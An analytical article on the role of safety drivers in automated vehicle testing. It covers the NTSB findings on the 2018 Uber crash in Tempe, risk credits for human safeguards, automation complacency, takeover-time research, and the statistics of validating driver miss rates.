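# Safety drivers in automated vehicle road testing after the 2018 Tempe fatality

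## The test driver's job and what failed in Tempe

Companies that develop automated vehicles test unfinished versions on public roads, with a trained employee in the driver's seat who watches the road and takes over when the vehicle makes a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these vehicles, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee in the driver's seat had been looking down towards her phone. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list last updated in April 2026, shows only one other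 completed investigation of a crash involving an automated driving system still in development, a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas.

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades vehicle automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and an ADS belongs to Levels 3 to 5. Equipment at the lower levels, such as adaptive cruise control or automatic emergency braking, only assists a human who remains responsible for the vehicle. The set conditions, called the system's operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its developer designed it. Uber's domain in Tempe covered routes it had mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain or snow.

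Simulators and closed courses contain only the situations engineers thought to include, so developers also test prototypes in ordinary traffic to find what they missed. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that built Uber's automated driving system, kept 40 test vehicles and 254 test drivers in Tempe for this purpose. The NTSB accepts that a system under development will contain errors. It is concerned that these errors occur among other road users, so it holds that the developer must anticipate them and have a way to handle them.

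The Tempe car relied mainly on its test driver to back up the automated driving system (ADS). A test driver supervises a prototype on public roads and takes over when needed. Uber called this person a "vehicle operator", and "safety driver" is also common. Uber required its test drivers to watch both the road and the ADS, keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. A takeover is the moment the human resumes steering or braking. A disengagement is any switch-off of the automated mode, whether by the human or the system, though the legal definition is narrower. In Uber's cars, a test driver could disengage the ADS by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob.

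Safety engineers would call the test driver a safety barrier, which is a measure that a developer counts on to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. The developer can estimate and check how likely a barrier is to fail. For a test driver, this is the miss probability, the chance that the driver fails to correct a dangerous system failure in time.

### The last six seconds

When it crashed, the car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, the last 19 of them in automated mode, and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop. Before setting off, the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had put her personal phone at the bottom of the centre console. Records from a video service show her account streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. The NTSB calculated from the inward-facing camera's footage that she was looking down towards the console for 34 percent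 of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier, on the stretch of North Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

The road was dry and had working streetlights. Vasquez looked down again about 6 seconds before impact. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg, who was about 350 feet ahead and 10 feet out from the central median, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, picked up an object that the software labelled "other", meaning unknown. The label changed to vehicle at 4.2 seconds, alternated several times between vehicle and other from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds, and became bicycle at 2.6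 seconds.

These changes mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its type and its tracking history (the record of where it had already been). Each time the type changed, the software discarded that history. It presumed no destination for an "other" object, so it treated the object as standing still. Once it had tracked a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane for a moment, it presumed that the object would continue along that lane. Neither prediction put Herzberg in front of the car, although she was walking steadily towards its lane.

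The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did so. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course for those drivers used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS again classified the object as "other" and planned to steer around it, since it was only partly in the car's lane. At 1.2 seconds, the ADS classified it as a bicycle and predicted that it would move straight across the car's path, so the steering plan no longer worked. The ADS now detected an emergency and, as programmed, held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, described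 an alert to the test driver at this point, but the NTSB states that none sounded when suppression began.

Vasquez looked up about 1 second before impact. The suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and an alert sounded as the ADS began to slow the car gradually. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the collision. The car had already slowed by a few miles per hour on the approach, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

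### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

Whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time depends on how much road the car needed to stop and where that driver would first have noticed Herzberg. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second. Tempe police measured the road's grip and found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which gives about 70 feet. Stopping time is speed divided by deceleration, which gives a little over 2 seconds.

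The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB did not assume that a good driver would have noticed her that early, because the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers seldom scan beyond their own lane. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision, just as Herzberg entered the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that a driver who applied maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. Counting from the radar's first detection, the driver would have had 3.5 seconds to brake.

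Both limits are stricter than they need to be. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the whole stopping time, which it put at 2.1 seconds, from the time to impact. But the 3.9 seconds to impact is how long the car took to reach Herzberg without hard braking, and a car braking to a halt averages only half its initial speed. The car needs about 2.2 seconds to cover 70 feet under full braking but would cover them in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph, so only 1.1 seconds should be subtracted. Working in distances gives the same result. Subtracting 70 feet from 243 leaves 173 feet, which the car covers in 2.7 seconds. From 350 feet the driver had about 4.3 seconds. A driver who waited the full 1.9 seconds before braking as hard as possible would have stopped some 50 feet short of Herzberg.

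A startled driver may not brake as hard as the car can. At 0.71 g, the hardest braking Uber allowed its software, the car needs 91 feet to stop, which cuts the time to react from 243 feet away to about 2.4 seconds. That is still well above the typical reaction time of about 1.5 seconds that the City of Tempe quotes from the federal road safety regulator.

The 243 feet is the weaker assumption. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew what he was looking for. The police used a far shorter distance in their conclusions. Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck* reports that detectives found 85 percent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV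 driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) gives 143 feet as the point where an attentive driver could have reacted, and adds that the car would then have stopped about 42.6 feet short. The difference between seeing and reacting is large at 44 mph, as the following figures for a car braking at 0.92 g show.

| Delay between noticing and full braking | Distance needed to stop | Noticing at 243 feet | Noticing at 143 feet |
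|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 135 feet | Stops 108 feet short | Stops 8 feet short |
| 1.5 seconds | 167 feet | Stops 76 feet short | Reaches Herzberg's path at about 26 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | 232 feet | Stops 11 feet short | Reaches Herzberg's path before braking |

Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has criticised both investigations, concludes that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision. He points out in *Death By Uber 4* that a pedestrian was unlikely at that spot and that people respond more slowly when supervising a reliable machine than when driving. If 143 feet is the right distance for noticing Herzberg, the table supports his conclusion for drivers who react at ordinary speed. However, the car did not have to stop completely to miss her, because she had almost cleared its path. According to the Phoenix New Times, the police calculated that braking would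 have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough time to walk 2.64 feet, and she needed 2.1.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive test driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That seems right, and the corrected arithmetic strengthens it. But the conclusion assumes a driver who was watching the road with a foot over the brake, as Uber's procedure required. Vasquez told police that she had been riding without her hands on the wheel or her feet on the pedals.

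### The other protections

Nothing else in the car was able to make up for an inattentive test driver, and this was largely the result of Uber's choices.

The first of these concerned the ADS's own brakes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the investigation's public file, describes the design. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (the 0.71 g mentioned above) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the ADS waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human a chance to act. If braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision, the ADS then braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

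Uber had the system wait one second before braking because an immature system often detects hazards that do not exist, and braking hard for them endangers the traffic behind. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a developmental system, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough in this case, because the ADS recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. With the build-up of deceleration limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared.

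The Volvo XC90 also had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were independent of the ADS and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked normally when a human drove, but Uber had them disabled whenever the ADS was engaged. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

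Volvo later simulated what its equipment would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and hit Herzberg at under 10 mph in the other three. In most of the 17, slowing without stopping was enough to let her walk clear. The warning alone might have been sufficient, since a driver who heard it would have had about 1.4 seconds to brake and still stop.

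These results come from the manufacturer, and the model assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's stated limit for its pedestrian function was also 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed as it approached. But the NTSB also had independent support from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, which re-created the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

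Uber restored the Volvo systems when it resumed road testing in December 2018. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority when. The incompatibility was real, but the two companies removed it within nine months. Uber also abolished action suppression, allowed emergency braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking can build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which cuts the time to full permitted braking from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. The software now keeps an object's history when its label changes and allows for pedestrians crossing mid-block. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

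Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, a much easier setting than a 45 mph road at night, so its report is weak evidence that the original worry was unfounded.

Two other safeguards had depended on people. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely looked at footage from the inward-facing cameras.

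### Probable cause and Uber's safety organisation

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It named three contributing factors at Uber, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture": inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of test drivers, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with their automation complacency. The other two contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

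Automation complacency is a decline in how well a person monitors an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. Nothing in Vasquez's file suggested she was a risk. She had completed Uber's three-week training and driven this route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* puts her total time in automated mode at 152 hours. She had no disciplinary record at Uber and had earned a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out licensing, experience, knowledge of the system, fatigue and intoxication as factors, although nobody tested her for drugs or alcohol after the crash.

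Green finds the ranking of causes hard to defend. He argues that if people are predictably bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, the company that put Vasquez in that position had far more time and knowledge to prevent the death. Calling her the probable cause, in his view, merely picks out the last person who could have changed the outcome. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame. In its analysis, it describes the distraction both as deliberate and, a page later, as a typical effect of complacency, so both sides of the dispute appear there.

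The evidence supports both descriptions. The show was already playing when the car reached the public road, so the driver's attention did not lapse gradually during the drive. But dozens of uneventful laps could plausibly have made watching a show seem safe. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, drew that connection in a concurring statement and said the same of Uber's managers, who had removed the second operator because everything was going so well. In judging the test driver as a safety barrier, blame matters less than the fact that Uber assumed the driver would be attentive and had no effective way of noticing otherwise.

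The finding on safety culture is based on how the company was organised. Before the crash, the division employed more than 1,000 people. It had a technical team for system safety but, according to the NTSB, no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also carried out a safety manager's duties. Instead of a plan, the company had a list of corporate "norms", one of which read "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter." Uber had some written rules but applied them unevenly. Its policy called for drug tests before employment, at random and after any crash, but Vasquez never took one. Its ban on phones was sound, and posters near the drivers' lounge repeated it. But the ban was part of a larger policy booklet, and the company had no record that she had acknowledged that specific rule.

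Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and commissioned an internal and an external review. After the reviews, it set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management, and moved operational safety and driver training there from the operations department. The people responsible for safety therefore no longer reported to those responsible for getting the testing done. Test drivers now sign the phone and disciplinary policies individually, and any employee can ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Uber also brought back the second operator and installed a driver monitoring system, which uses cameras and software to estimate whether a driver is watching the road and raises an alert when the driver is not.

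The external reviewers' main recommendation was a safety management system like those airlines use, with set procedures for identifying risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The system was still at an early stage when NTSB investigators visited in May 2019, and Uber's head of operational safety expected it to take four or five years to implement fully. The NTSB concluded that the plan, together with the new oversight of test drivers, "begins to address" the deficiencies behind the crash, and recommended that Uber complete the plan. Uber had resumed road testing about eleven months before the board adopted its report in November 2019.

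## Estimating how much risk a test driver removes

Checking that a test driver works as a safeguard means estimating the miss probability. Chemical plants and refineries have relied on people as safeguards for decades, and their engineers have rules for how much risk reduction they may credit to a person. Those rules are a useful starting point, although a plant operator typically has minutes to respond and a test driver has seconds.

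The rules come from layer of protection analysis. An analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, multiplies this by the probability that each protection fails, and compares the result with a target. Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without any protection. If an operator misses one high-level alarm in ten and an automatic valve fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years. The multiplication only works if the protections fail independently, so the method limits which protections an analyst may count.

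### What a human barrier must show

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes current practice for independent protection layers (IPLs) that consist of a person responding to a problem. That person must be independent of whatever caused the problem and of the other protections, capable of the response, and able to complete it in time. The company must also test the response periodically, keep the results and audit the testing.

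Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviews such claims. A complete barrier has to "detect – think – do", but companies often consider only whether the operator will detect the hazard. HSE refuses to credit operators with reducing risk when they depend on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or have other demands on their time.

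A test driver can meet some of these conditions easily. Braking is simple, and a driver looking through the windscreen does not depend on the car's sensors unless they wait for the ADS to sound an alert. An ADS that has failed to recognise a pedestrian will probably not sound one. The tablet in Uber's cars also competed for the driver's time.

*Omega 20*, a guide from INERIS, a French state institute for industrial risk, turns similar criteria into a score. A human barrier starts at level 2, which corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Assessors deduct up to two points each for weaknesses in detection, diagnosis and action. Level 1 counts as a tenfold risk reduction and level 0 as none. Detection loses a point if finding the relevant information takes noticeable effort, and action loses a point if the person has no time margin or is exposed to danger. A test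 driver on a fast road at night would plausibly lose both points and end at level 0. On a quiet street at 25 mph, the driver might lose only one and end at level 1. Because the scores are judgements, INERIS wants the people who do the job to be present when assessors make them.

Similar rules limit the credit for adding a second person. INERIS allows assessors to add the scores of two human barriers only if they could not both fail for the same reason, such as a fault in shared equipment. If the second person acts only after the first has failed, their response times add together, and in a car there may not be enough time for both. Bridges (2010), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, warns against counting colleagues as a check on each other's mistakes, because trust builds quickly within a work group.

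### The usual credit of one in ten

According to Bridges, the standard failure probability for a human response is 0.1, provided there are at least 20 minutes before the accident becomes unavoidable. Bridges and colleagues now accept 0.1 without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, acts alone, and can see whether the response is working. Similarly, British guidance in HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm with an operator response as a low-integrity protection that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. To claim a larger reduction, a company has to manage the operator and alarm as part of a full safety system.

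Even under favourable conditions, a person is therefore usually credited with no better than a one-in-ten chance of failure. Bridges objects to companies that claim this figure just because they have a written procedure and a training programme, and says that they must test a person as they would test a component. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, likewise questions whether companies do enough to ensure that operators succeed 90 percent of the time.

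A test driver has far less than 15 minutes to respond. Bridges and colleagues also exclude any response that requires diagnosing a novel fault, and developers test on public roads largely to find faults they did not foresee. That exclusion may not rule out braking, because a driver who notices the car heading for a pedestrian can brake without knowing why the software is wrong, but the driver has to notice the problem first.

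Bridges and colleagues offer a formula for responses that do not qualify automatically. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiplies it by penalties for poor conditions and by a practice factor. Barely adequate time multiplies the rate by ten, and a boring task that requires full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies it by five. The practice factor is (250/N)^0.6 + 0.4 × (N/1000)^2, where N is the number of times a year that the operator practises or performs the response.

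With both penalties, someone who makes the response 250 times a year fails about 4 percent of the time. The failure rate rises to about 10 percent at 50 times a year and about 25 percent at once a month. At once a year, the calculated rate exceeds 100 percent, so the person earns no credit. Real responses count as practice, so a more reliable ADS gives its test driver less practice unless the developer adds drills.

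These percentages illustrate a tendency and are not estimates for real test drivers, because the formula was built for industrial plants. The same category in the formula contains both the fivefold penalty for boredom and a multiplier of 0.2 for an "obvious diagnosis". Supervising an automated car could fit either description, and the assessor's choice between them changes the answer by a factor of 25.

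### How a better system can increase the risk

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, address test drivers directly. They outline a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to support three claims:

- The test driver is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
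- The test driver manages failures adequately.
- The ADS fails in a pattern that a human can supervise effectively.

This argument differs from ordinary process-safety practice in its claim about the pattern of failures. A plant's analyst normally treats the operator's failure probability as fixed, whereas Koopman and Osyk expect it to change as the ADS improves. They distinguish five regions.

| How often the ADS fails dangerously | Effect on supervision |
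|---|---|
| Constantly, for example by trying to leave the road every few seconds | The developer should stop road testing and return to development |
| Moderately often | The driver tends to stay alert, because another failure is likely soon; the main risks are a wrong response and eventual fatigue |
| Infrequently | The driver may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while failures are still common enough to be dangerous |
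| Very infrequently, and the ADS detects most of its own failures | Even a fairly disengaged driver may cope, given enough warning |
| Essentially never | The driver is there in case this expectation is wrong, and is hard to evaluate |

They consider infrequent failure the most dangerous region and call it the "valley of degraded supervision". A developer should therefore supervise more rigorously as a system moves from immature to moderately mature. Relaxing supervision at that stage is tempting because the driver seems to have less to do. Uber did relax it when it went from two operators to one. The need for extra rigour fades only when the ADS alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary human driver.

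The number of uncorrected failures per mile is the number of dangerous failures per mile multiplied by the probability that the test driver fails to correct one. The following figures are invented.

| Dangerous failures | Share the driver misses | Average distance between uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 0.1% | 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 2% | 50,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 20% | 500,000 miles |

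From the top row to the second, the ADS becomes ten times more reliable, but the car becomes twice as dangerous because the driver is twenty times as likely to miss a failure. The risk would not have risen if the driver had missed no more than 1 percent of failures. In the bottom row, the ADS has improved so much that the car is the safest of the three despite a poor supervisor. Even if the driver missed every failure, the car would be no more dangerous than in the top row.

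The example also shows why applying a credit of one in ten to every system would be misleading. The driver reduces the number of uncorrected failures by a factor of 1,000 in the top row, 50 in the middle row and 5 in the bottom row. A developer that assumed a factor of 10 throughout would understate the driver's effect 100-fold for the crude system and overstate it twofold for the mature one.

A lower failure rate per mile may not reduce the total risk to the public, because developers usually drive more as their systems improve. A million miles of testing at the middle row's rate would produce 20 uncorrected failures, and so would ten million miles at the bottom row's rate. Not all of these failures would cause a crash, since another road user has to be in the way.

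Koopman and Osyk treat this product as only one part of the total failure rate. For example, a test driver who brakes hard for no good reason can cause a collision that the ADS would have avoided. Their curves are also hypothetical, so a developer cannot use them to find where the valley begins for a particular car and crew.

### Vigilance and complacency

Evidence that people supervise reliable machines badly is old and fairly consistent. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* reports that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks, a finding it dates to about 1950, and that complacency sets in after a relatively short period of diligent supervision.

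Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh provided the classic experimental evidence on complacency in 1993. Their participants, who were not pilots, performed several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines for faults and sometimes missed them. After about 20 minutes, participants detected far fewer of the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures well in both cases.

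This last result suggests that a developer could reduce complacency by giving the driver nothing else to do. But the sessions lasted only half an hour, and failures came much more often than they would in a mature test car. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Removing the tablet is sensible, but a driver with only an empty road to watch may still look away from it.

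Green writes on his website, Visual Expert, that complacency is strongest when the supervisor intervenes least. He cites a simulator study in which people supervised a system that predicted whether pedestrians beside the road would cross.

INERIS warns of a similar effect outside the laboratory, where an operator whose inspection rounds have never found a fault may become convinced that the rounds are pointless. It recommends surprise visits, spot checks and instruments to sustain attention. In-cabin cameras can serve the same purpose in a test car. The operator's attention lapses because of a reasonable conclusion drawn from experience, not tiredness or boredom. Vasquez may have drawn a similar conclusion after dozens of uneventful laps.

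### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured how quickly people take over far more often than they have measured whether people notice that they need to. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 percent.

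Liang and colleagues discuss an earlier meta-analysis in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In another dataset, covering 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, and the manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The manufacturers' figures are probably closer to a test driver's performance, but an average of completed takeovers excludes cases in which the driver never reacted.

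The averages also hide the slow responses that matter most. Most people typically take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. In one experiment in the review, people who were watching a video took control an average of 1.97 seconds after a combined visual and audible alert, with a standard deviation of 0.95 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, about 1 in 26 of them would have needed more than 4 seconds. A developer that allowed 4 seconds, about twice the average, would therefore have a miss probability of about 1 in 26, even though every driver responded to an alert.

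A driver leaving the curve at Tempe had 2.7 seconds to start full braking, almost exactly the average response time in the meta-analysis. An attentive test driver should respond faster than a participant who has to put down a phone, but 2.7 seconds left little margin for a slow response.

### Why alerts make takeovers easier

An alert removes the hardest part of a test driver's job, which is noticing that something is wrong. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) used a typical design. Its 57 participants played a memory game in a simulator while the car drove itself. Between 30 and 60 seconds into each session, three beeps and a text message warned them that the car would hit an obstacle in seven seconds. The researchers had told them to take over immediately when alerted.

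The study excluded 16 of its 513 takeovers because participants had acted before the request or had forgotten to press a button. That was reasonable for a study of how people respond to requests, but a test driver has to act without a request when the ADS does not detect its own mistake.

Moving the experiment into a real car does not solve this problem. For *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) put 14 people in a modified Toyota on a test track. An audible request came 30 seconds after the automation started, and reaction time depended on the participant's other task and the car's speed. The participants had practised the procedure and knew that a request would come.

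In a silent failure, the driver's time to respond starts running when the hazard appears, whether or not they are looking. If a driver has 4 seconds in total and needs 1.5 to react after seeing the hazard, they can still respond in time as long as they look up within 2.5 seconds of its appearance. Vasquez's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. During a look that long, this driver would react too late to about 90 percent of hazards that appeared at random moments. An alert could prevent many of these late reactions, so a study that always provides one will greatly underestimate the danger of inattention.

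Visual Expert goes further and concludes that a supervisor is unlikely to avoid a collision if the car does not request a takeover well in advance, which seems too pessimistic as a general rule. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using driver-assistance systems on real roads. It examines 6,206 of them in detail, leaving out those where the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Among takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged 65.6 percent of the time, so people do intervene without waiting for the system to hand over control.

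The same data show that danger can continue after a takeover. The car was still closing on the vehicle ahead in 2,031 disengagements. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A developer that stops measuring when the driver touches the brake will therefore overestimate the safety margin.

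However, Wang and Zhou started from recorded takeovers, so their data cannot show how many necessary takeovers never happened. Their subjects were also using driver-assistance systems, which require constant supervision but are finished products. None of these recent studies measured how often professional test drivers miss silent failures, which is the figure needed for a safety case.

### How many trials would prove it

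Even a developer that set out to measure the miss probability, p, would need a lot of data. Suppose its drivers face n dangerous failures and correct all of them. If the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

To show that the miss probability is below 10 percent, the developer needs 29 trials without a miss. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299 such trials, and below 0.1 percent about 3,000. A single miss in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 1 percent target then takes around 475 trials.

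Industrial practice often falls short of this standard. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, where operators passed every test of 12 alarm responses, each tested 5 to 12 times. With no failures, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 45 percent after five tests and 22 percent after twelve, so no single response has enough evidence for the usual credit of one in ten. Combining all 98 tests lowers the bound to 3 percent, which is sufficient if the responses are similar enough to count together, as the sites believed. But the testers handed each operator a card describing the alarm, so they did not measure whether the operator would have noticed it, which is where most of the uncertainty about a test driver lies.

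A developer could instead count the failures that occur naturally on the road. At one dangerous failure per 1,000 miles, it would need roughly 300,000 miles to collect 300 of them. At one per 100,000 miles, it would need 30 million, and its engineers would change the software many times before then. Each change can alter the pattern of failures and the driver's performance, so older trials gradually become less useful. This evidence is therefore hardest to gather when the ADS rarely fails, which is also when the driver is less likely to be alert and the evidence is most needed.

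A developer that wants to prove the whole vehicle safe by driving it needs even more testing. Koopman (2018) suggests testing for three to ten times the expected distance between serious accidents. If that distance is 100 million miles, the vehicle would need 300 million to a billion miles of testing. The lower figure is consistent with the 3/n rule for a record without accidents. A reliable test driver would prevent many serious accidents during testing, so the record would make the ADS look safer than it is.

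Staged failures on a closed course are much faster to collect, but a driver who knows that something will go wrong is in a different state from one in the third hour of an ordinary shift. The plant operators' drills had the same weakness. When Bridges asked the sites how to improve the drills, one suggestion was to add stress and surprise.

All these sample sizes assume that trials are independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that some failures are neither random nor independent, which limits any statistical argument from road testing. Human misses are also likely to cluster around particular drivers, shifts or routes. In a fleet of 100 test drivers, for example, 95 might never miss a failure while five regularly watch their phones and miss half. The average miss probability would be 2.5 percent. If the developer tested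 ten randomly chosen drivers 30 times each, it would have a 58 percent chance of selecting none of the five. It would then record 300 successes and wrongly conclude that its drivers miss fewer than 1 percent of failures.

Testing all 100 drivers three times each would take the same number of trials and would almost certainly expose the problem. The chance that the five inattentive drivers would get through their 15 trials without a miss is about 1 in 33,000, if they used their phones during the trials as they do at work.

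## Choosing how many people supervise the car and where they sit

A developer worried about a few inattentive test drivers can try to identify them or put a colleague beside every driver. Uber's cars in Tempe carried two people until the autumn of 2017. Other developers have since moved the supervisor to the passenger seat or a remote office, which changes what that person can do and how quickly they can do it.

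### The two-person crew

According to the NTSB, Uber divided the work between two employees. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, monitored the car's path and noted anything of interest, such as unexpected behaviour by the ADS or an unusual event in traffic. Engineers use such notes to improve the software, but making them takes a person's eyes off the road, so having a tagger lets the driver keep watching. Between notes, the tagger can also look out for hazards and check that the driver is watching the road.

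Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting its cars with the dashboard tablet. It told investigators that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do, and that having one person in each car allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez began training as an event tagger and switched to sole-operator training on 25 October.

The NTSB agreed that the tablet made note-taking simpler. But it found that the remaining person had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Uber had also lost a second person who could notice hazards and remind the driver of her responsibilities. The NTSB based these conclusions on reasoning about the job, not on a comparison of how often one- and two-person crews missed hazards.

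The crash is better evidence for the risk of losing a colleague in the car than for the risk of a heavier workload. Vasquez was looking at her phone, not the tablet, and anyone in the passenger seat would have had most of a 39-minute drive to notice. Removing the tagger also weakened Uber's other check on its drivers. Supervisors usually reviewed in-car video only after somebody reported a possible violation, and although Uber encouraged test drivers to report one another, a driver working alone had no colleague in the car to do so.

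When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and called them both "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat had only to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The one in the passenger seat tagged events and also monitored the road and the ADS. Uber introduced the driver monitoring system, the lower speed limit and the one-mile route at the same time, so its later record cannot show how much the second person contributed.

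### How much two people miss together

Suppose two people supervise the car, each misses 10 percent of hazards, and either can brake. If their misses are independent, the second person misses 10 percent of the hazards the first one misses, so together they miss 1 percent. The figure will be higher if they tend to miss the same hazards, for example because low sun or a parked van hides a pedestrian from both of them, or because both believe the software always handles a certain junction well.

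If 30 percent of each person's misses have a cause that affects them both, together they miss 3 percent of hazards for that reason. Each also misses another 7 percent for separate reasons, and these misses coincide on about 0.5 percent of hazards (0.07 × 0.07). The crew therefore misses about 3.5 percent of hazards, about a third as many as one driver would, rather than a tenth.

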